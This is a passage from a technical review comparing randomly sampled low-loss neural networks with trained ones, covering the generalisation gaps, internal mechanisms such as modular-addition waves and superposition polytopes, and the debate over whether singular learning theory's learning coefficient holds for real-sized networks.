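| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 11.7 | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 6.7 | 88.5% | 13.5 |

Both kinds of training stayed ahead of random sampling in every combination of dataset, model and training-set size. The lead always shrank between 30 and 300 images, but SGD's lead sometimes grew between 300 and 600. It rose from 6.5 to 7.1 points for the deeper model on MNIST, and on Fashion-MNIST from 7.3 to 8.4 for the base model and from 6.1 to 6.8 for the deeper one. These increases are too small to show that the trend reverses, because SGD runs had standard deviations of several points, but the results also give no sign that the lead is about to disappear.

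A lead measured in percentage points also tends to shrink because both methods are approaching 100%. The ratio of their test errors shows no consistent trend. With 30 MNIST images, the typical base network made 1.7 times as many test errors as one trained with GD, and with 600 images it made 2.2 times as many. Against SGD the ratio fell slightly, from 1.6 to 1.4, and on Fashion-MNIST the ratio for GD fell from 1.7 to 1.4. So whether training loses its advantage as data accumulate depends on the dataset, the training method and the measure of advantage.

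A smaller gap in accuracy also doesn't necessarily make trained networks more typical. Pakman and colleagues found that the volume becomes more sharply concentrated around its most common test accuracy as the training set grows. Suppose the logarithm of the volume falls with the square of the distance from that peak. When SGD's lead over the peak drops from 11.7 to 6.7 points, trained networks become less rare only if the curvature at the peak rises by a factor of less than about three. Pakman and colleagues show that the curvature rises in every case but give no figures for it.

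### Does the amount of data explain the disagreement?

The number of training examples can't fully explain why these results differ. Yang and colleagues used 250 MNIST images and found typical networks ahead of SGD by about 8 points. Pakman and colleagues used 300 and found SGD ahead by 6.5 to 14.9 points, depending on the model. Typical networks were ahead on the spiral with only 40 examples, while Peleg and Hein still found SGD ahead with 128.

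The number of parameters per training example fits the results better:

| Experiment | Parameters | Training examples | Parameters per example | Which did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, MNIST | 362 | 250 | 1.4 | Typical, by about 8 points |
| Zhang, spiral | 116–258 | 40 | 3–6 | Typical, by 9–12 |
| Yang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 43,604 | 2,500 | 17 | Typical, or about equal |
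| Pakman and colleagues, base model, MNIST | 75,958 | 600 | 127 | SGD, by 6.7 |
| Pakman and colleagues, base model, MNIST | 75,958 | 300 | 253 | SGD, by 11.7 |
| Peleg and Hein, digits 0 and 7 | 43,746 | 16 | 2,734 | SGD, by 13.5 |

Experiments that vary width support this reading, since they change the number of parameters while the data stay the same. Peleg and Hein found that widening the network helped SGD relative to typical networks, as did Yang and colleagues. In Pakman and colleagues' data, SGD's lead was larger for the wider model than for the base model in five of six comparisons. With GD, the same was true on Fashion-MNIST but not on MNIST.

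Pakman and colleagues' results also allow a more direct check, because the base model with 300 images and the wider model with 600 both have about 253 weights per image. On MNIST, SGD's lead was similar, at 11.7 points for the base model and 10.2 for the wider one. On Fashion-MNIST, it was 7.3 points for the base model and 11.7 for the wider one. If the ratio of weights to images affects SGD's lead, then other factors do too.

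The effects of width and depth on typical networks also vary between studies. Zhang found that typical networks improve with depth and get worse with width, the pattern that *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* proves for matrix factorisation. Peleg and Hein found that depth hurts and width makes no difference. In Pakman and colleagues' networks, width helped slightly in five of six cases, while depth helped in three and hurt in the other three.

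### What theory adds

Theorists can settle the question exactly for linear classifiers. In *How abundant are good interpolators?*, Chen and El Alaoui (2026) studied two classes of points scattered around opposite centres. They proved that, when the number of examples per dimension is small enough, all but an exponentially small fraction of the classifiers that fit the data have nearly the same test error. In their numerical comparisons, gradient descent achieved a lower test error than this typical value over a wide range of settings.

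If each class centre lies two standard deviations from the midpoint and there is one training example for every ten dimensions, their equations give a typical test error of about 40%, provided the theorem applies in this case. A much simpler rule adds up the training points, counting those from one class as negative, and uses the total as the weights. It also fits practically all the training examples, but its test error is about 14%. The best possible classifier has an error of 2.3%. Good classifiers are therefore easy to find even though they are extremely rare among those that fit the training data.

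Typical performance improves with more examples per dimension, which fits the interpretation based on the ratio of parameters to data. It also improves when the classes are further apart. Ryan Theisen, Jason Klusowski and Michael Mahoney had earlier argued that good classifiers are abundant. Chen and El Alaoui trace the disagreement to an assumption that holds only if the distance between the class centres grows with the dimension. Typical performance could likewise differ between two image datasets with the same number of examples if the classes are easier to separate in one.

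*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) extended the argument for narrow teachers to deep ReLU networks with continuous weights drawn uniformly from a bounded range. If a network of width w and depth d can compute the true function, a random network of width W and depth D that fits n examples has an error at most of order wdWD/n, ignoring logarithmic factors and constants. The bound is therefore useful only when n is well above wdWD. For a true function of width 10 and depth 2, and a network of width 64 and depth 3, that product is 3,840. This is far more than the number of images in Pakman and colleagues' experiments, so the theorem and those experiments don't conflict. Because the theorem gives only an upper limit on the error, it leaves open whether gradient descent does better.

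### Other differences between the experiments

A serious weakness of the table of parameters per example is that all the results favouring typical networks come from one line of work. That work used continuous weights, a uniform measure over a box and networks matched by training loss, and any of these choices could matter as much as the ratio of parameters to examples.

Pakman and colleagues restrict weights to ±1, which may put typical networks at a disadvantage. The narrow-teacher argument relies on switching off spare neurons, which is easy when weights can be zero or close to it. With weights of ±1, a spare neuron always has full-sized connections, and its effect disappears only if other neurons happen to cancel it. But the networks they trained have the same restriction, so it is unclear whether it hurts typical or trained networks more.

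The effect of the reference measure depends on how networks are selected. The size of the box makes no difference to a ReLU network without biases if the only requirement is zero training errors. It matters a great deal if the network must also have a low cross-entropy, because a network in a large box can reach a low loss by having large weights, even if some images are only just on the right side of the decision boundary. In a small box, it needs wide margins relative to the size of its weights. Chiang and colleagues found that random networks with lower normalised loss generalise better, so selecting by loss within a small box probably improves the typical network's score.

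### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A single experiment could test all of these explanations if it varied them independently. It could use the MNIST digits 3 and 5, which are harder to tell apart than 0 and 7, with networks of about 1,000 and 10,000 parameters and training sets of 32 and 320 images:

| | 32 images | 320 images |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 parameters | 31 per image | 3 per image |
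| 10,000 parameters | 313 per image | 31 per image |

If only the amount of data matters, the results should differ between the columns but not the rows. If the ratio of parameters to examples matters, the two combinations with 31 parameters per image should give similar results.

The experimenter would repeat all four combinations with three reference measures: uniform over a box, Gaussian with the same variance, and ±1. If binary weights explain the disagreement, typical networks should be ahead with both continuous measures and behind with ±1. A difference between the uniform and Gaussian results would show that the shape of the measure also matters.

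If every run records the training errors, training loss and test accuracy together, an experimenter can test the effect of matching on loss without extra sampling. They can select from the same sampled networks by zero training errors or by a chosen loss, and see whether that changes which do better on the test set, the sampled or the trained networks. The trained networks should start from Kaiming-scaled weights, with a learning rate tuned on separate images. The experimenter should record their test accuracy throughout training to compare them with the sampled networks at every loss.

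With 32 training images, Guess and Check can directly sample networks that make no training errors, as Peleg and Hein did for these two digits. The larger training sets would need a density-of-states method. Running that method with 32 images too would show whether it reproduces the Guess and Check results before anyone relies on it for the larger sets.

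## Do typical low-loss networks share an internal mechanism?

Few experiments have both sampled low-loss networks from a stated measure and examined their internal mechanisms. Most of the experiments below study networks produced by training, and one samples typical networks but sorts them by test accuracy.

### Adding numbers with waves

Researchers know in detail how trained networks do modular addition. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained networks with one hidden layer of 512 neurons to add modulo p = 23. After training, each neuron's weights followed a cosine wave. Up to a scale factor, the incoming weight for the number j was cos(ωj + φ) and the outgoing weight for the answer j was cos(ωj + 2φ). Here φ is the neuron's phase and ω is 360°·k/p, where the whole number k is the neuron's frequency.

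Three neurons are enough to show how this works. Take p = 5 and k = 1, so that ω = 72°, and let the activation function square its input. To compute 3 + 4, each neuron adds its incoming weights for 3 and 4, squares the sum, and multiplies the result by its outgoing weight for each possible answer:

| Phase φ | Sum, squared | Score for 0 | for 1 | for 2 | for 3 | for 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
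| 0° | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.08 | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.08 |
| 60° | 1.17 | −0.59 | −1.15 | −0.12 | 1.07 | 0.78 |
| 120° | 2.50 | −1.25 | 1.68 | 2.29 | −0.26 | −2.45 |
| Total | | −1.59 | 0.61 | **1.96** | 0.61 | −1.59 |

The three neurons disagree, since their highest scores go to 0, 3 and 2. But the total is highest for 2, which is the remainder when 7 is divided by 5. With evenly spaced phases the errors cancel for any inputs x and y, and the total score for an answer z is

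3 cos²(ω(x − y)/2) · cos(ω(x + y − z))

The second factor is largest when z is the right answer. The first factor sets the signal's strength, which is 0.65 for 3 + 4 but only 0.10 for 0 + 2. These two strengths are swapped for neurons with k = 2, so a network with both frequencies always has at least one strong signal. The trained networks of He and colleagues were organised the same way, although they used ReLU. Their neurons covered all 11 possible frequencies, and the phases within each frequency were spread evenly.

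Networks can vary this scheme, as the Clock and Pizza solutions do. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that the variants are all instances of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which reconstructs a number from its remainders. If that is the right level of description, these trained networks share a mechanism. But training could still produce wave-based solutions for reasons unrelated to how much of parameter space they occupy.

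### Is the general rule less complex than a lookup table?

A network can also fit the training sums by memorising them. One way to compare memorising and generalising solutions is by their learning coefficients. Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023), in *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, estimated the local learning coefficient of trained networks for a range of primes p. For networks that generalised, the estimate was about 8p, twice the theoretical minimum for a network with a single wave-based circuit.

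The researchers replaced addition with a random table of answers so that the networks could only memorise. For p × p tables with p up to 25, the LLC was close to the number of training examples, 0.8p², apart from a constant offset. At p = 25, ignoring the offset, the LLC is about 500 for memorising and 200 for the general rule. This comparison is flawed because the memorising networks had learned a different task, so the two kinds of solution were not fitted to the same data.

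At p = 53, the estimated LLCs were also all within about 10% of one another, even though the networks learned between four and seven circuits. If the true coefficients are that close, they give little reason to expect a typical network to have one number of circuits rather than another.

In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) removed the flaw by following networks through grokking on a single dataset. They used a squaring activation, p = 53 and 1,024 hidden neurons, and repeated the run with 100 random seeds. The LLC peaked while the networks were memorising, then fell as validation accuracy climbed, although training accuracy hardly changed. Cullen and colleagues interpret this as a move from a complex solution to a simpler one that dominates the posterior.

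Their formulas don't support that ranking as clearly as the measurements do. For a generalising network with K neurons in general position, they derive λ = K(3p − 1)/2, which is about 80,900 here. For a memorising network they derive a lower range, from about 2,800 to 27,100. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the memorising formula treats the first layer as frozen and so omits any constraints on its weights. A generalising network would also have a lower coefficient if it effectively used fewer neurons, but it would have to use fewer than 344 distinct neurons for the coefficient to fall below the top of the memorising range.

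The measured LLC of the trained networks grew in proportion to their width, so Cullen and colleagues concluded that a wide network is not just a narrow one with unused neurons added. Panickssery and Vaintrob found a much weaker dependence on size, so it is unclear how many of a wide network's degrees of freedom remain unused when it implements the general rule.

Models with a lower LLC also don't always generalise better. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) mentions a test on sine-wave data in which a wide ReLU network that memorised had a lower LLC than a model that generalised. But the generalising model was a linear regression on waves, so the two did not share a parameter space and could not compete in the same posterior.

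All these estimates describe the neighbourhoods of trained networks, not the total volume of each mechanism, so they show at most that the general rule is less complex.

### The entropy of generalising networks

Sampling gives more direct evidence. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, used a version of Wang-Landau sampling to estimate the entropy at each combination of training loss and test accuracy. They studied one-layer transformers trained on half of an arithmetic table modulo 67. Their method moves continuous weights along gradients, which let them sample networks with hundreds of thousands of parameters. It still took about 6,000 GPU hours for simple addition.

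At low training loss, the networks with the highest entropy generalised well on addition and on the harder operation x² + y. Networks trained with AdamW, a standard optimiser that includes weight decay, spent a long time at the same loss with much lower test accuracy. On a third operation, x³ + xy² + y, neither the trained networks nor the highest-entropy networks generalised. The sampler found some networks with about 20% test accuracy, against 1.5% for random guessing. Generalising networks therefore don't dominate at low loss on every task, even when some networks do somewhat better than the typical ones.

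These results depend on a measure that Zhang and colleagues chose with training in mind, which was uniform over a box covering the values that weights normally reach. When they instead fixed the overall size of the weights at a value known to prevent grokking, the highest-entropy networks kept only a small lead over trained ones at all three widths tested.

*Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) cites this work as support for the volume hypothesis. The work is weaker evidence for a shared mechanism, because Zhang and colleagues sorted networks by test accuracy. A network that adds correctly on unseen pairs must have captured the rule, but it could use the Clock, the Pizza or something else. To find out, an experimenter could replace test accuracy with an order parameter, such as the share of each neuron's wave content at its strongest frequency. With p = 23, this share averages about 0.27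 for random Gaussian weights, compared with 1 for a neuron that follows a single wave.

The same choice of variable affects another of their conclusions. They found no dip in entropy between memorising and generalising networks, and argue that this refutes the account of grokking as a first-order phase transition. Rubin and colleagues, who proposed that account, tracked the overlap of individual neurons with the target in a different architecture. Test accuracy can hide a barrier that an internal measure would reveal. For example, networks with 50% test accuracy might include both damaged wave-based networks and improved lookup tables. The entropy at 50% could then be high even if no easy path connects the two groups.

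### Pentagons and hexagons

The clearest case in which researchers have both sampled the posterior and identified the structures is a toy model of superposition, a very small network that has to store more features than it has hidden neurons. Anthropic researchers introduced this kind of model in 2022. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) studied a version with six features, two hidden neurons and 18 parameters. Each input has one active feature, which the network compresses into two numbers and then reconstructs.

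Each feature has two weights, which can be drawn as an arrow in the plane. In one solution, five arrows point to the corners of a regular pentagon and the network ignores the sixth feature. In another, all six arrows form a hexagon. The hexagon has a lower loss (0.0482 against 0.0687), but it constrains three more parameters: the sixth feature's two weights and its bias. Each adds 1/2 to the learning coefficient λ, which is 8.5 for the hexagon and 7 for the pentagon.

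The hexagon's weights are also larger, which costs it about 2.75 units of free energy under the Gaussian prior. Its total free energy is lower than the pentagon's when

0.0206 n > 1.5 log n + 2.75

This happens at about n = 601. Without the penalty from the prior, it would happen near n = 445, so the choice of reference measure has a visible effect.

Chen and colleagues tested this by sampling the posterior from random starting points, with ten datasets at each value of n. The samples switched from mostly pentagons to mostly hexagons between 600 and 700 examples. Below 400 examples, they found the samples harder to classify, and they warn against giving much weight to the agreement with theory in that range.

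SGD can stop at an arrangement of the arrows that is improbable under the posterior. With 1,000 examples, it moved through a series of plateaus that matched known arrangements, from variants of a square to a pentagon. Each observed step lowered the loss and raised the estimated LLC, but no observed run went from a pentagon to a hexagon. Under the free energy formula, hexagons are about 1,700 times as probable as pentagons with this much data, so a network that stops at a pentagon is atypical. Most of the evidence suggests that each step SGD did take corresponds to a switch in the posterior at some n, although the calculation was inconclusive for two steps.

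Lakkapragada later tried to predict the timing of these steps, with little success. He trained 60 such models and compared the change in free energy with the time between jumps, but the direction of the relationship depended on the method used to detect the jumps. In a similar test on modular addition, 168 of 500 networks grokked, and the change in free energy was only weakly related to how long grokking took.

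The posterior favours the hexagon partly because the hexagon has lower loss, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of volume. It does show that the posterior can favour a specific internal arrangement, and that the favoured arrangement can change with the amount of data.

### Changing the data to favour an algorithm

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) studied small transformers trained to decide whether a sequence of parentheses was correctly nested. The training data left out sequences such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order. A network could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by comparing the numbers of the two kinds of parentheses. Its answers on the missing sequences showed which method it had learned.

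Changing the data can change the LLC of each algorithm, even if both get every example right. Wang and Murfet estimated how much giving each training example more weight would change the LLC around networks of each type, and used the results to design two new datasets. One was meant to raise the LLC of the nesting algorithm, and added sequences that were correctly nested except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. The other was meant to raise the LLC of the counting algorithm, and added sequences with nearly equal counts.

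They then trained 100 networks on each dataset. The table gives the average accuracy on the missing sequences, where the nesting algorithm scores near 1 and the counting algorithm near 0:

| Training data | Change in LLC | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.310 |
| Almost nested sequences added | Rose for nesting, hardly changed for counting | 0.004 |
| Almost equal sequences added | Fell for both, more for nesting | 0.497 |

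With almost nested sequences added, all 100 networks learned to count. The other dataset was meant to make nesting more common by raising the LLC of counting. Nesting did become more common, but the dataset lowered the LLC of nesting instead. In both cases, the algorithm whose LLC fell relative to the other's became more common.

The added examples may also have affected training directly, since an example that makes an algorithm's weights harder to get right could slow the learning of that algorithm as well as shrink its volume. Training on the original data produced both algorithms, which is another reason to doubt that volume alone decides the outcome. At equal loss, even a small difference in LLC gives overwhelming posterior odds, so a posterior sample would almost always use the same algorithm unless the free energies nearly tied. Wang and Murfet did not sample the posterior, so we can't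 tell from their experiment which algorithm is typical.

They also reweighted the training text of a language model with three million parameters to control its induction circuit. This circuit finds an earlier occurrence of the current word or word fragment and predicts that whatever followed it will follow again. Removing the relevant examples from the training loss almost entirely prevented the circuit from forming, and quadrupling their weight made it form sooner. Reweighting is a practical way to influence a mechanism, but it isn't a test of volume because it changes how much the mechanism lowers the loss.

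### A circuit in a billion-parameter model

In larger models, researchers have not yet compared two complete mechanisms for the same task. Ji and colleagues asked the narrower question of whether the parts of Pythia-1B that matter most to a computation are also the most tightly constrained. They used the task of closing nested brackets of several types. When the next symbol was a closing bracket, the model's top prediction was correct about 60% of the time.

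They first identified a circuit of 26 components, out of 144 attention heads and processing blocks, without using any geometry. To check it, they removed the part of the circuit's activity that represents which brackets are open, and accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing random parts of the same size left accuracy near 60%. They then estimated an LLC for each of the 144 components by varying only that component's weights. Removing components with higher estimates tended to change the predictions more, with a rank correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, the correlation was only 0.16.

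Ji and colleagues also tested whether the LLC adds anything to Fisher information, an older measure of how sharply a model's predictions change as its weights move in each direction. Fisher information approximates the loss around the trained weights as a bowl, so they calculated how much the LLC estimate would change if they included the rest of the loss. Where the model's predictions stayed nearly the same, the typical correction was 0.032%, so at this scale the estimate was almost entirely a summary of the Fisher information.

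Even so, different summaries can give different results. The LLC roughly counts the constrained directions, while the trace of the Fisher matrix adds up their steepness. During training, the importance of the circuit's components had a median correlation of 0.56 with the trace, but only 0.09 with the LLC. These components gained influence mainly by making the loss steeper in directions that were already constrained. However, much of the trace's correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model, so the trace tracks individual components less closely than the 0.56 suggests.

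Measuring components one at a time can also miss a role they share. The eight attention heads in the first layer can partly compensate for one another's removal, so removing all of them does far more damage than the individual removals combined. Changes in the sum of their Fisher traces correlated with the summed effects of removing each head separately (0.71), but not with the effect of removing all eight together (0.03).

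### The same picture drawn in different ways

The strongest evidence against a shared mechanism comes from networks that draw pictures. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked, with networks of the same architecture trained by SGD to reproduce the same images.

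The Picbreeder and SGD networks produced nearly identical images but were organised differently inside. In the Picbreeder network for a skull, many hidden neurons had symmetrical patterns that corresponded to parts of the image, and changing a single weight could open the mouth or close an eye. In the SGD network, similar changes distorted the picture in ways that made little visual sense. Kumar and colleagues describe the SGD network's organisation as fractured and entangled.

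Because the networks agree on practically every pixel, the difference can't come from a gap in the training data. So a network's function doesn't determine its mechanism, even when the architecture is fixed. But neither method samples from the reference measure. Picbreeder's networks evolved through many generations of human choices, and SGD started from random weights with the final image as its only target. The fractured solution could fill most of the volume, or both solutions could be rare.

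### Preferred, less complex or merely found

The evidence falls into three groups. The first includes the earlier results on coding schemes and specialisation, which also come from posterior calculations and sampling.

| What the evidence supports | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The posterior prefers a particular internal structure | Hexagons over pentagons with enough data (Chen and colleagues); coding schemes in wide networks; specialised neurons in teacher-student models |
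| Generalising solutions are less complex or have more volume, but their typical mechanism is unknown | Lower LLCs after grokking (Cullen and colleagues); higher entropy at low training loss (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Training finds a structure, whose share of the volume is unknown | Waves in modular addition (He and colleagues); counting or nesting parentheses (Wang and Murfet); the bracket circuit in Pythia-1B (Ji and colleagues); fractured pictures (Kumar and colleagues) |

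## Does singular learning theory apply to networks of real size?

Several comparisons above rely on the learning coefficient, which describes how low-loss volume shrinks as the loss tolerance goes to zero. With n training examples, the relevant tolerance for the posterior is roughly 1/n, not zero. Researchers disagree about whether the learning coefficient predicts volume well at that tolerance in a network with many weights.

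### An exponent that depends on the tolerance

Take a single weight between −1 and 1 with the loss

L(w) = w⁴ + s²w²

If s is exactly zero, the loss is w⁴ and λ = 1/4. For any other s, however small, the loss is a bowl close to w = 0 and λ = 1/2. The two terms are equal at w = s, so the loss looks like w⁴ at tolerances well above s⁴ and like a bowl at tolerances well below it. With s = 0.1, the change comes near ε = 0.0001, or about 10,000 examples:

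| Tolerance ε | Examples (about 1/ε) | Width of the low-loss interval | Exponent at this tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.617 | 0.26 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.157 | 0.36 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 0.020 | 0.50 |

The learning coefficient is 1/2, but measuring the exponent with 100 examples would give about 1/4. With s = 0.01, the change from 1/4 to 1/2 would come at about 100 million examples.

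The error grows quickly with the number of parameters. Suppose the loss is a sum of d such terms, one for each weight, again with s = 0.1. With a million examples, ignoring the s²w² term overestimates the posterior weight by a factor of about 3.3 per parameter. These factors multiply, so for 1,000 parameters the overestimate is a factor of about 10⁵¹³. If s also varies between parameters, each changes over at a different amount of data, so the total exponent changes gradually instead of all at once.

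### Vaintrob's case

Vaintrob (2025) accepts in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that singular learning theory is correct for any fixed network with enough data, but he objects that real networks may never have enough. He compares the theory to the harmonic oscillator in physics, which describes many systems well near equilibrium but not all systems everywhere.

Vaintrob argues in part that small changes can destroy exact degeneracy. In the example above, λ = 1/4 requires s to be exactly zero, but s could differ slightly from zero if a network of tanh neurons can only approximate the true function, or even because of rounding error. He therefore expects the true limit to be an ordinary bowl, apart from symmetries built into the architecture. In the worst case, the data needed to guarantee that the limiting formula holds is exponential in some power of the number of parameters.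 In the one-weight example, the formula starts to hold at around n = 1/s⁴, so if s halved with every added weight, the data needed would grow sixteenfold each time.

Vaintrob accepts that worst-case bounds are often far too pessimistic, so he also gives two examples where he thinks the theory fails in practice. One is modular addition in wide networks, where mean-field calculations describe each neuron's weights as a random draw from a fixed distribution. The main term in the free energy is then a fixed amount per neuron, given by an integral over the distribution. This amount need not be rational, whereas a learning coefficient always is. In an idealised version, this description holds until the number of examples is exponential in the number of neurons.

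The other example is a two-layer linear network that learns to reproduce a matrix. A matrix combines independent patterns, whose strengths are its singular values. Its rank is the number of nonzero singular values. For a 100 × 100 matrix of rank r and a network with r hidden neurons, Lakkapragada gives a parameter count that yields λ = r(200 − r)/2, which is 2,187.5 for rank 25.

Vaintrob notes that the singular values of real weight matrices are rarely zero. Most roughly follow a power law, in which the i-th largest is i^(−α) with α between about 0.3 and 0.5. To treat such a matrix as low-rank, n must be much larger than 1/s² for every singular value s we keep and much smaller than 1/s² for every one we drop. With α = 0.5, 1/s² is i, so keeping the first 25 of 100 values would require n to be much larger than 25 and much smaller than 26. The 75 dropped values also contain about 26% of the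 matrix's total squared size, so together they are not negligible.

This small calculation supports Vaintrob's claim that there is no gap at which to cut the matrix. He also argues that the theory predicts the wrong power law for the free energy as n grows, but he omits most of the mathematics behind this claim, so it is not an established result. He acknowledges that factorising one matrix may be a poor model of learning in a whole network. But Ji and colleagues also found no gap between large and tiny curvatures in their measurements of Pythia-1B, which is consistent with his view.

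### Degeneracy in wide networks

Watanabe (2026), in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*, argues that singularities still matter in wide networks. He studied networks with one hidden layer of H tanh neurons, trained on pure noise, so the correct output is always zero. With one input and one output, λ is about √H/2, which is 5 for 100 neurons and 50 for 10,000. If each neuron added a fixed amount to λ, that increase in width would multiply λ by 100 instead of 10.

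For larger networks, Watanabe derives an upper bound on λ by considering neurons with small incoming weights. Tanh is nearly linear near zero, so thousands of these neurons compute almost the same few functions, and their outgoing weights can vary in many ways that cancel out. Restricting the incoming weights to small values reduces the volume, while the freedom in the outgoing weights increases it, and the bound comes from balancing these two effects. With 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 hidden neurons, λ is at most about 13,700. A regular model with the same two million parameters would have λ = 1,000,000. If the incoming weights were fixed at random values, λ would still be 500,000.

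Width alone therefore does not remove degeneracy. But the bound grows with width H as H^(M/(M+1)), where M is the number of inputs. With 100 inputs, making a network 100 times as wide multiplies the bound by about 96, which is hard to distinguish from growth in proportion to width. The theorem also assumes that examples far outnumber neurons. The network can represent the zero function exactly, so the theorem doesn't cover the slight mismatches that Vaintrob considers typical.

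### Degenerate functions are not always simple

Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, objects that the theory would not explain generalisation even if its formulas were accurate. A polynomial with 500,000 coefficients fitted to 50,000 points should generalise badly, but a network with 500,000 parameters trained on 50,000 images of digits generalises well. Classical learning theory already explains why both would generalise with unlimited data, so the puzzle is why the network generalises from limited data. The dominance of degenerate solutions helps it do so only if those solutions also compute simple functions.

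Skalse's counterexample is a polynomial of degree four. Its constant term is a single weight, its coefficient of x is a product of two weights, and so on up to five weights for x⁴. The functions 1 and x⁴ both fit a training point at (1, 1), and he states that x⁴ has the lower learning coefficient. By the rules for sums and products, however, λ is 5/2 for both, because each of the five coefficients contributes 1/2 whether or not it is zero. A model with one weight makes his point better:

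f(x) = w³ + (1 − w³)x⁴

This model fits the training point at every w. It computes x⁴ at w = 0 and the constant 1 at w = 1. λ is 1/6 when x⁴ is the target and 1/2 when the constant is the target, so the more complicated function is more degenerate.

Skalse concludes that the theory leaves out the map from parameters to functions, which determines a network's bias. Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, disputes this in a comment. He points out that the learning coefficient depends on that map, which is why an unusual map can give unusual results. Both points can be true, since the theory starts from a given map and doesn't explain why the maps of neural networks should favour simple functions.

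Murfet largely agreed in the comments on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. He thought the theory comes close to explaining how models with more parameters than data can generalise at all, but is far from explaining why neural networks in particular do so on natural data. He said it was then most useful for understanding phase transitions and emerging structure. Skalse also thought it might help with phase transitions, and agreed that λ and simplicity are probably correlated in neural networks.

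### What the theory adds to Boltzmann weighting

Some critics ask what singular learning theory adds to the Boltzmann factor e^(−nL), which the posterior already uses. Integrating this factor over any region, with respect to the reference measure, gives the region's exact weight, whether or not the region is singular. The theory approximates that integral and predicts how it changes with n.

It also distinguishes between settings that compute the same function. In the earlier model that outputs w₁w₂x, every point on the cross of solutions computes zero, so counting functions can't separate them. But at a tolerance of 0.000001, about 42% of the low-loss area lies in the central square where both weights are between −0.1 and 0.1, even though that square contains only 10% of the cross's length.

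Skalse points out, with his own example, that this concentration depends on the loss being analytic. If we replace w₁²w₂² with the smaller of w₁² and w₂², the solutions form the same cross, but the central square contains only about 10% of the low-loss area at any small tolerance. Skalse doesn't think the non-analytic losses of ReLU networks are a serious problem on their own, because analytic functions can approximate ReLU, but he thinks they could matter in combination with the infinite-data limit.

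Another common objection is that gradient descent is not Bayesian. Skalse rejects it, because he thinks that gradient descent behaves much like posterior sampling.

### What estimates at finite scale measure

Defenders of the theory acknowledge that the infinite-data limit may not suit real networks. Murfet lists this among the open questions in his reply to Skalse. He told AXRP that he uses the theory anyway because the classical theorems do not hold for neural networks at all, since different parameters can give the same model. A thorough Bayesian theory therefore has to allow for degeneracy. Hoogland also presents degeneracy as the central idea in his talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*.

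The formula can work with little data. In the toy model of superposition, it correctly predicted roughly when the posterior would switch from pentagons to hexagons. But that model has only 18 parameters, so it doesn't test Vaintrob's concern about high dimensions.

*Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* proposes that an LLC estimate for a language model describes a simplified loss that leaves out the rarest patterns in the text. Lowering the temperature brings weaker patterns into the estimate, such as a pair of adjacent words that makes up one in 10,000 pairs, which has a strength of √0.0001 = 0.01 in this analysis. This could explain why estimates are often stable even though training rarely reaches an exact minimum of the full loss.

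The supporting theorem has strict conditions. With the settings Chen and Murfet used for Pythia-6.9B, a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, it requires the curvature of the loss to stay below 30 in the region the sampler visits. They could not find curvature measurements for large transformers, but other researchers had estimated a curvature of 150 in a trained image classifier with only 270,000 parameters.

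Vaintrob also thinks that LLC estimates are useful at finite scale. He praises several of the field's experiments but thinks researchers should describe the results in terms of free energy and heat capacity instead of singularities. The two vocabularies overlap. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) notes that λ is the specific heat at low temperature if we treat the loss as an energy. The remaining dispute is whether a calculation based on singularities can predict the measured values.

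### A measurement that could decide

The most informative experiment would measure the LLC over a wide range of temperatures and network widths. In *Memorization-generalization in practice*, Vaintrob proposes varying the temperature. For simple algorithms, he expects the LLC estimate to stay flat over some temperature ranges and jump where the added noise disables another group of circuits.

His essay *The generalization phase diagram* (2025) uses a task to show why a network's complexity could change in steps. A program has to recognise ten-letter strings that start with certain prefixes. With an alphabet of 100 letters, the list has one prefix of one letter, 100 of two letters, 10,000 of three letters, and so on. The prefixes of each length match 1% of all strings. A program that always answers "no" is wrong 10% of the time. Cutting the error to 9% requires memorising one prefix, 8% requires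 101, and 7% requires 10,101. The complexity of the task therefore depends on how much error we allow.

An LLC estimate at finite temperature depends on the temperature. A commenter objected that changing the temperature only multiplies the loss by a constant, which can't change the LLC, but that is true only of the limiting exponent. For the loss w⁴ + s²w² with s = 0.1, the estimate would rise from about 0.27 at nβ = 100 to 0.49 at nβ = 1,000,000.

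Modular addition would be a good test because both sides make claims about it. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes networks with squaring neurons that can represent the task exactly if they have at least 2p − 1 of them. Such networks have no mismatch to spoil the singularity. An experimenter could compare them with tanh networks, which can only approximate the solution, and use all p² sums so that the loss is known exactly. The two accounts make different predictions:

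| Measurement | If singularities determine the volume | If a distribution over neurons does |
|---|---|---|
| LLC estimate as nβ rises, at fixed width | Levels off at a value that theorists can calculate from the singularity | Keeps changing over the range that matters in practice |
| Value of nβ where it levels off | Changes little with width | Rises steeply with width, perhaps exponentially |

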